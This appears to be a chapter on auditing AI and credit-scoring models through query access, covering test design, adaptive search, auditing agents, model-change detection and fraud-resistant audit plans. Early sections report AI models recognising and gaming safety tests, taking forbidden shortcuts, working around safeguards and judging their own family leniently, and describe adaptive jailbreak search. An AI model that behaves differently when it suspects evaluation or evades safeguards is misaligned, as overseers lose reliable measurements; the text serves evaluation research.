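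In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Opus 4.6 identified more tests than its predecessor (80%, up from 72%) but said so less often (2.3%, down from 11%). Anthropic describes a simulated emotional-support conversation with Mythos 5.1 in which nobody mentioned grading, yet readouts of the model's internal activity repeatedly referred to the conversation as a graded exercise. Written reasoning may also become less informative in general. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

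Asking a model whether it is in a test creates a different problem, because the question itself suggests that it might be.

### What suspicion does to the result

If the model suspects a test in a share r of the prompts, the auditor measures a mixture:

measured gap = r × (gap when the model suspects a test) + (1 − r) × (gap when it doesn't)

Suppose the lender's model has a gap of 0.15 with real customers but only 0.02 on prompts it classifies as tests, and it classifies 80% of the auditor's prompts that way. The auditor will measure an average gap of 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.046, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. More queries would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 0.046 instead of 0.15.

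Safety tests can also underestimate how well models behave in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

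Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Saying that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective and naming a wrong one both changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. So the share of prompts that a model recognises as tests doesn't determine how wrong the result is.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a single sentence, in a small experiment from November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when a line at the start said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's, because the line hints at the objective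 as well as revealing that there is a test.

Internal readouts don't establish whether awareness of being tested makes a model behave better or worse either. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1 transcripts that its monitoring had flagged, and found some cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and behaved well, and others where it treated the situation as a test but still misbehaved. The main complaint in cheema's article is that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is in Mythos 5.2 but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour.

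An auditor can estimate part of the effect of test cues by sending the same prompts twice, with and without a line that announces a test, and reporting both results. If the results differ, the audit depends on whether the model is told it is being tested. If they agree, both versions may still look like tests, so the auditor also needs some cases from real use for comparison. One source is conversations that users have agreed to donate.

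### Fixed prompts and adaptive search on the same models

Many audits of language models look for failures instead of measuring a gap between groups. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested fixed prompts and adaptive search on the same models. They looked for three kinds of failure:

- In the self-affirmation task, the model gives in when a user wrongly challenges a correct answer.
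- In the inference-memory task, the model fails to use something from earlier in the conversation.
- In the jailbreaking task, the model complies with a harmful request.

The fixed prompts came from existing benchmarks. The adaptive method, called EMBER, trains a second language model to write the auditor's side of the conversation. This model sends a message to the target, and a program or another model scores the reply 1 if the failure occurred and 0 if it didn't. Training then makes the second model more likely to send the messages that produced the failure. Huang and colleagues define a method's success rate as the share of its test conversations that produce the failure.

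With a few thousand queries, adaptive methods reached average success rates of 45%, 19% and 77% on the three tasks. The fixed prompts produced few failures or none. The self-affirmation prompts date from February 2024, and models released within a year had near-perfect scores on them. The adaptive results show that the newer models could still fail in the same general way, but on different prompts.

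This comparison somewhat favours the adaptive method, because the fixed prompts were written for older models. A new fixed set might do better for a while. Huang and colleagues also tested an intermediate family of methods, which they call "offline", and these had some success on two of the three tasks. One of them reads the target's earlier replies before writing its next message, which makes it adaptive in the sense used here, so "offline" in their usage doesn't correspond to batch auditing.

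The training rule explains why adaptive search needs several rounds, and also when it struggles. EMBER writes a group of messages for the same starting point, and each message gets the training signal

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

If two of eight messages succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The auditor can send all eight at once because it doesn't need the scores until the next update. But if none of the eight succeeds, they all have the same score and the method learns nothing from them. For a failure that the untrained writer triggers once in 1,000 attempts, more than 99% of groups of eight would contain no successes. EMBER tries to reduce this problem by choosing a general strategy before writing each message, so that it explores a wider range.

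If a failure is common, the auditor doesn't need adaptive search. Suppose 10% of fixed prompts trigger the failure, and an adaptive method needs 3,000 training queries before it succeeds 45% of the time. If we ignore any failures found during training, the fixed prompts take fewer queries until the auditor wants almost 400 examples of the failure. If only 1% of fixed prompts work, the adaptive method takes fewer queries once the auditor wants more than about 31 examples.

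The method searches for messages that cause the failure, and few customers write such messages, so a success rate of 45% does not mean that customers encounter the failure in 45% of conversations. An auditor who wants to know how often something happens in ordinary use should send a random sample of ordinary prompts, and can send them all in one batch.

### Automated auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another one by talking to it, without special training for each kind of failure. Anthropic used such agents to audit Mythos 5.1, running about 4,100 sessions from a list of about 2,100 scenarios, mostly written by hand. In each session, an investigator model received a scenario, played the user, and simulated or supplied the target model's tools. A judge model then scored the target's behaviour on several dozen dimensions.

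The investigator can rewind a conversation and try something else, which lets it adapt without showing the target its failed attempts. One session may therefore contain dozens of conversations from the target's point of view. The investigator can also write messages in the target's name or change how much the target reasons. Outside auditors can't do all of this, because Anthropic doesn't offer some of these functions to commercial customers. They can run similar audits with Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic has used for external comparisons in a system card.

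Auditing agents are useful because serious failures can be very rare in ordinary use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of responses. At that rate, 4,100 randomly chosen responses would contain less than one example on average. An auditing agent finds more examples by creating situations where such behaviour is more likely.

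The drawback is that the scores don't measure how often a behavior occurs in practice. Anthropic warns that many scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because they depend on the choice of scenarios, and that they are mainly useful for comparing models. It also notes that most sessions are in English, that very long tasks get limited coverage, and that flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

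An auditor should also check whether the judge is fair. Mythos 5 judged the sessions with Mythos 5.1, so one Claude model was grading another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic asked Claude models to grade bad behaviour that was attributed either to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was about 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told the behaviour was Claude's, the first clear bias of this kind since Opus 4.7. The bias is small, but an outside auditor comparing companies could guard against it by using judges from several developers.

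Fixed test sets are better for comparing models because every model answers the same questions. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions each, and one gets 80% right and the other 82%. If they answered different random questions, the difference would be only 1.1 standard errors. Now suppose they answered the same questions, and only the better model was right on 40 of them and only the other was right on 20. The difference is then about 2.6 standard errors, because the 940 questions that both models got right or both got wrong no longer add noise.

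Adaptive sessions lose most of this advantage, since two conversations diverge as soon as the targets reply differently. Anthropic keeps some of it by starting every model's sessions from the same list of scenarios, which makes the results roughly comparable. The investigator's freedom within each session gives better coverage. But the comparison is valid only if the investigator and the judge stay the same. An auditor who upgrades either of them has to run the older models again, because an apparent decline in safety may otherwise come from a better investigator.

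### Adaptive choice of benchmark items

Adaptive querying can also reduce the number of questions needed for an ordinary benchmark, where each question has a known right answer. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method borrowed from computerised school exams, which give harder questions to students who are doing well.

The method first uses earlier models' results to estimate a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question. Discrimination measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model with ability θ then answers correctly with probability

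p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and its answer provides an amount of information about θ equal to

a² × p × (1 − p)

After each answer, the method updates its estimate of θ and picks the question that provides the most information at that value. A question that the model has a 50% chance of getting right provides 0.25a² of information, and one with a 95% chance provides about 0.05a². If the questions have equal discrimination a, about five of the easy ones provide as much information as one with a 50% chance.

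Hofmann and colleagues used one fiftieth as many questions as standard random sampling on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and obtained more valid and less variable results. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used around 40 questions and came close to the ability scores from a full benchmark of about 5,600.

As in the search for the lender's cutoff, the auditor saves queries by using prior knowledge. The auditor needs results from many earlier models on the same questions, and the same questions have to be hard for the new model. This assumption fails if the new model was trained on some of the answers. But one wrong answer does less damage than in the cutoff search, because it only shifts the estimate of θ, which later answers can correct.

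Each model sees only a small part of the question bank, so one audit reveals less of it to the platform. But because the method favours the most informative questions, models of similar ability will often get the same ones. An auditor who wants to protect the bank can choose at random among several good questions, though this makes the audit slightly less efficient.

The method also works only for measuring a single ability. To find the lender's parity gap, the auditor would need a comparable model of how applicants' features affect the decisions.

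### Checking which model answers

All of these results can be useless if the API serves a different model from the one advertised. A company that hosts someone else's model may compress it to save money or fine-tune it without telling customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a statistical test to check whether the API's answers come from the same distribution as the genuine model's.

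The auditor sends a fixed list of prompts to the API several times and runs the genuine model on the same prompts. It then compares the two sets of answers with a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

average similarity within the API's answers + average similarity within the genuine answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Similarity here can simply be the share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If answers match at 30% of positions within the API's set, 32% within the genuine set and 31% between the sets, the result is zero. If they match at only 25% of positions between the sets, the result is 0.12. A permutation test on the labels "API" and "genuine" shows whether such a value could be due to chance.

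With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to commercial APIs for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 of 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test doesn't show why they differed, and some causes may have been harmless.

Comparing an API's answers with those of a trustworthy copy of the model is a batch method, because the auditor can write all the prompts in advance. Such a copy is available for open-weight models but usually not for closed ones. Without one, the auditor can compare current answers only with the API's earlier answers or with those from another channel. A platform that recognises the test could serve the genuine model only to the auditor, so the auditor should use an ordinary customer account and ordinary prompts.

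To watch for changes over time, an auditor needs a test cheap enough to repeat. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the log-probabilities that some APIs return, which show how likely each possible next token (piece of text) is according to the model. The auditor repeatedly sends a short prompt, requests a single token, and tests whether the average log-probabilities have shifted. This method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It doesn't work if the API hides the log-probabilities, and it detects only changes since monitoring began, so it can't show whether the model was the advertised one at the start. An auditor who runs it every day also needs a statistical test that accounts for repeated checks.

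This kind of monitoring matters most to an auditor who sends queries slowly. Suppose the lender updates its language model halfway through the 200-day audit, and the gap rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The auditor would measure a gap of about 0.15, which is wrong for both models. An update is much less likely to happen during a batch that finishes in an afternoon.

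## Planning the schedule: one batch, a few rounds or continuous checks

An auditor can send its queries in a few rounds instead of in one large file or hundreds of separate exchanges. In the search for the lender's cutoff, one extra round eliminates most of the queries.

A round of m queries divides the remaining scores into m + 1 intervals, and the answers show which interval contains the cutoff. After r rounds, the auditor has placed the cutoff in one of

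(m + 1)^r

intervals. The table shows how many queries it takes to tell 1,024 intervals apart. Suppose the lender really refuses every score up to and including 600. The last column counts the false approvals it needs to make the auditor report a cutoff of 512.

| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries | False answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 89 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
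| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Adding a second round saves 961 queries, and adding eight more rounds saves only another 52. If the auditor only wants to estimate the parity gap to within 0.05, it needs 18 queries in one round, seven in two rounds, and five with full adaptation.

A two-round search is slightly harder for the lender to fool than a ten-round one, because the lender has to falsely approve the scores 512, 544 and 576 in the first round.

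Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, prove that even the best method for finding an item in an ordered list of n items takes on the order of k × n^(1/k) queries in k rounds. For 1,024 items and two rounds, this formula gives 64.

A few rounds can also be enough for less orderly problems. In *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021) tested a method for identifying one of many possibilities with yes-or-no tests. In one experiment, they used it to identify which of 415 chemicals a patient had been exposed to by checking for up to 79 symptoms. With three rounds, the average number of tests was very close to the theoretical minimum of about nine. On artificial data with 10,000 possibilities, the results stopped improving after about six rounds.

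In each round of these experiments, however, the tester reads the answers as it works down a fixed list, and stops when they have ruled out enough possibilities. An auditor who must send each round as a complete file has to decide its length beforehand. Ghuge and colleagues prove that this raises their upper bound on the number of queries by a factor of at most r/η, where r is the number of rounds and η is the accepted chance of failure. For three rounds and a 10% chance of failure, the factor is 30. The real increase may be much smaller, but an auditor limited to complete files shouldn't expect the savings seen in the experiments.

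### When extra rounds save little

The cutoff search is efficient because each answer rules out many scores. Suppose instead that the lender treats one of 4,000 applicants specially, and the auditor can find that person only by checking people individually. Brânzei and colleagues show that such a search takes about

n × (k + 1) / (2k)

queries on average. That is 4,000 in one round, 3,000 in two and 2,000 with full adaptation. Extra rounds save queries only because the auditor can stop after finding the person, and they never save more than half.

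For some properties, a limited number of rounds gives almost no advantage over a single batch. A regulator might want to know whether improving an application, for example by adding a guarantor, can turn an approval into a refusal. For a model with n yes-or-no features, *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (2025) proves that any test with a fixed number of rounds needs at least √n queries, up to logarithmic factors. A single batch of roughly that size is known to be enough.

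Other problems need a particular number of rounds. Suppose ten answers give, in binary, which of 1,024 places the auditor should check next. The auditor needs 11 queries if it has two rounds, but has to check all 1,024 places if it has only one. Ghuge and colleagues extend this example to longer chains, where the auditor needs one round for each link. A lender that passes applications through several models in turn could create a similar chain, but the auditor would have to know about that structure to use it.

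For a complex credit model, the auditor usually doesn't know of any such structure. If the model can fit any pattern of decisions, Godinot and colleagues' no-gain theorem applies however many rounds the audit has. Splitting the audit into rounds can still help the auditor catch mistakes in its own method, but it won't limit a later model swap.

### The planning steps

The auditor should settle the following points in order, because each one narrows the choices that come after it.

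1. Name the threat. If the auditor fears false answers, it has to consider what the platform can foresee. If it fears a post-audit swap, only the final record of queries and answers matters. If it trusts the platform, it can simply pick the cheapest way to get an accurate estimate.

2. Establish whether the platform will know of the audit. Slow delivery through a recognised account gives almost no protection, so an announced audit needs canaries, a hidden audit set or a second source. An unannounced audit needs queries that look ordinary.

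3. Find out what is known of the model class. Godinot treats knowledge of the class as a separate level of access from the model's weights, so a regulator can ask for it without demanding the model itself. The auditor then needs some way to check the disclosure. Without one, it should plan as if the class were unknown.

4. Fix the metric, the tolerance and the precision. The auditor should write these down before it sees any answers, because a platform that fails one measure can point to another. Godinot recalls the dispute over COMPAS, the software that predicts reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that its false-positive rates differed by race, and the developer replied that the software satisfied other measures of fairness.

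5. Count the contacts the channel allows. A contact is one chance to send queries and read the answers. A website may allow thousands, while a formal request to a bank may take weeks and allow two. Platforms can also use negotiations over access to limit the number of queries, which makes the estimate less precise and a false pass more likely. The auditor should calculate the sample size first, and refuse a quota that is too small for it.

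6. Choose the schedule and its protections together. An auditor who can use earlier answers should start by considering two rounds, since later rounds usually save less. One who can't should write a fixed list, and send it slowly only if that helps the queries blend in. A useful compromise is one large batch followed by a few individually chosen queries, which *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017) calls tail-adaptive testing. The auditor can use the later queries to check suspicious answers.

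### Repeating old queries and sending fresh ones

After an audit, the auditor can repeat some of the old queries. Because this compares answers about the same people, chance differences between samples can't obscure a change in the model. But a lender planning to swap models will preserve every answer it knows the auditor has.

To get round this, the auditor can secretly collect a reserve of answers through an ordinary channel during the audit, and repeat only those queries later. Suppose the lender passes with approval rates of 60% for group A and 55% for group B, then lowers group B's rate to 45%. This changes 5% of all decisions, so 59 randomly chosen reserve queries have a 95% chance of including at least one changed decision.

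The auditor needs fewer queries if it picks people for whom a changed decision could widen the gap. The swap refuses 10 of every 55 people who were approved in group B, so querying 15 of the people approved there is enough. The lender could instead widen the gap by approving more of group A, and querying 11 people who were refused there would cover that case. These 26 queries catch either change about 95% of the time, and an even mixture of the two about 94%. Godinot similarly suggests that future work concentrate on the inputs that most influence the audited metric.

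Fresh queries are much less sensitive. If the auditor draws a new random sample of 400 people and compares its gap with that of the first 400, the difference has a standard error of about 0.07, so an increase in the gap from 0.05 to 0.15 would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time.

The auditor still needs new queries, because an audit can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If group B's new applicants have lower incomes than those in the original sample, the lender may refuse more of them under the same rule. Repeating the old queries would return the same answers, so the auditor would have to sample current applicants to see that the gap had grown.

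### Model fingerprinting

A model fingerprint is a set of answers that helps show whether two models are the same. Developers first used fingerprints to look for stolen copies of their models, and Godinot's thesis discusses using them to monitor a model after an audit.

The thesis proposes a simple baseline called the Anna Karenina Heuristic, after Tolstoy's line that every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Good models give many of the same right answers, so their mistakes are more distinctive. The tester picks inputs that the original model gets wrong and checks whether the other model makes the same mistakes. In experiments on image classifiers, the heuristic performed as well as most of the more complicated methods. For most methods, performance levelled off after 50 to 100 queries.

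The same idea could help in auditing the lender. Suppose its model makes the wrong decision for 14% of applicants, and a swap changes 5% of all decisions without affecting overall accuracy. Half of the changes must then correct old mistakes, so about 18% of the old mistakes disappear. An auditor would need 16 queries about old mistakes to have a 95% chance of detecting the swap, compared with 59 queries chosen at random.

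But if the lender widens the gap by refusing more people in group B who would have repaid, it adds new mistakes without changing the old ones, so the fingerprint stays the same. The auditor also has to know which decisions were wrong, and that is hard to determine when an applicant never got a loan.

The published detection rates are also hard to apply to audits because they come from tests for stolen models, where the aim is to recognise a copy even after the thief has modified it. With 100 queries, the baseline recognised every fine-tuned copy in the tests, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An auditor wants to detect the modification, because a fingerprint that treats a fine-tuned model as the original could miss the change that made it unfair.

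The auditor therefore has to set its own threshold, usually by simulating the changes it expects. Godinot warns that this gives no guarantee against changes nobody anticipated. Many updates don't change the parity gap, so an alarm doesn't prove wrongdoing, and the auditor should respond by measuring the gap again.

### Continuous checks on language models

For language models, some checks are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports on hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints. A model therefore has a fair chance of changing during an audit that takes that long. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

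By the paper's estimate, a year of monitoring costs $0.14 with this method and $146 with model equality testing, which compares samples of whole answers. The cheaper method needs log-probabilities, which many APIs don't provide. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works without them by searching for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, the equivalent of a loan applicant right at a lender's cutoff. On these prompts, a tiny change in the model can visibly change how often each token appears. This approach costs about one thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's output.

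The tied prompts are specific to each endpoint. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for all models. Like the wealth in the betting test, the evidence it accumulates remains valid however often the auditor checks it. A fixed set makes long-term comparisons easier but gives the provider more opportunities to recognise the prompts.

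### Three worked plans

The next table applies the planning steps to three audits. The query counts below are illustrative calculations based on the lender example.

| | Complex credit model | Website eligibility checker | Disclosed scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Regulator | Journalist | Regulator |
| Main threat | False answers, then a swap | Recognition by the platform; updates during the study | False cutoff or hidden exceptions |
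| Does the platform know? | Yes | No, unless it notices | Yes |
| Model class | Unknown or very flexible | Unknown | One cutoff on a known score |
| Precision | Whether the gap exceeds 0.05 | Whether the gap exceeds 0.05 | Cutoff to within one point |
| Contacts | One file | About a dozen queries a day | Two |
| Schedule | One batch with a hidden audit set | Fixed list over 12 weeks | Two rounds |

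#### A regulator's announced audit of a complex credit model

The regulator assembles a list of 20,000 recent applicants, half from each group, and the lender commits to a decision for each of them. The regulator then uses the protocol by Godinot and colleagues to secretly retrieve 4,000 of the decisions, enough that an honest lender with no gap between the groups rarely fails by chance.

A lender with a gap of 0.15 could still have a 95% chance of passing the fairness test if it falsified about 6% of the file. The regulator therefore includes 60 canaries, applicants who have privately told it what the lender decided. If each canary has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, they catch this lender about 95% of the time. The lender could falsify fewer answers, but it would then be more likely to fail the fairness test. However many it falsifies, its chance of passing undetected is at most about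 5%.

This plan depends on the two groups being the same size. If group B made up only a tenth of the file, the lender would need far fewer false answers, and the same 60 canaries would catch the lender only about half the time. The plan also can't prevent a swap that affects people outside the file. To check for such a swap, the regulator can ask 750 new applicants from each group every year what decision they received, which is enough to estimate the current gap to within about 0.05.

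The worst failure would be a leak of the canaries' names. To check for one, the regulator waits until it has the answers, then contacts another 60 people chosen at random from the file. If all the canaries match but several of the new people report different decisions, the lender probably knew who the canaries were. The direction of the mismatches helps rule out an innocent model update. An update would probably change decisions both ways in both groups, whereas a cheating lender mainly turns refusals into approvals in group B or approvals into refusals in group A.

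#### A journalist's unannounced scraping study

A journalist wants to test a lender's online eligibility checker, which gives an instant answer before a formal application. The model is unknown, so the journalist writes a fixed list of 800 invented applicants, slightly more than the sample-size formula requires for a true gap of 0.15. A program submits them in random order at irregular times over 12 weeks, and submits the two applicants in any matched pair far apart.

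The journalist adds two kinds of checks. Every week, the program submits the same ten applicants near the border between approval and refusal, changing only details that shouldn't matter. If several of the lender's decisions on them change in the same week, the lender has probably updated its model, and the journalist should analyse the periods before and after separately. These checks take 120 queries. Volunteers also submit close copies of 60 randomly chosen applicants from their own homes, on the same day as the originals. The whole audit takes 980 queries, or about 12 a day.

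If the lender has recognised the program, the answers volunteers receive will start to differ from those the program receives, which will make the groups look more equal. If the lender gives false answers to 5% of the program's queries, the 60 copies have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false answer. A single mismatch could have an innocent cause, such as the volunteer's location, so the journalist should repeat the query through a third connection before accusing anyone.

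Even a successful study has limited scope. The journalist chose the applicants, so the measured gap may differ from the gap among real customers. The lender may also use a different model for its final decisions. Publishing the list of applicants makes it unsuitable for a follow-up, so the journalist may want to keep some applicants unpublished.

#### An audit of a disclosed scoring rule

In the last case, the lender publishes its formula for the score and states that it approves everyone above a single cutoff. The regulator finds the cutoff in two rounds of 31 queries each. It adds 100 random applicants to the first round, which brings the total to 162 queries. Once it knows the cutoff, it can predict the decision for each of those 100 people. If hidden exceptions affect 3% of applicants, there is about a 95% chance that at least one prediction will be wrong.

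A lender that recognises the audit could use a false cutoff for all 162 answers, and the answers would still be consistent with each other. The regulator therefore asks 40 real applicants what decisions they received, 20 with scores up to 100 points above the reported cutoff and 20 up to 100 points below it. If the lender reported 512 but really uses 600, it has refused most of the upper group. Even if the true cutoff is 15 points above the reported one, the upper group has about a 96% chance of including someone the lender refused, assuming the scores are evenly spread. Because the regulator knows the reported rule, it can choose canaries near the cutoff, which are much more informative than random ones.

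The clearest warning would be if the lender approved a lower score than one it refused. A single cutoff can't produce that result, so either some answers are false or the lender doesn't use the rule it disclosed. Either way, the regulator should abandon the search and treat the model class as unknown.

The lender could also add a short list of exceptions after the audit, or a list too small for the 100 random applicants to reveal. But the regulator can monitor the cutoff itself with two queries a month, one just above it and one just below. It can use new people each time, because the formula already gives the expected answer for each person.
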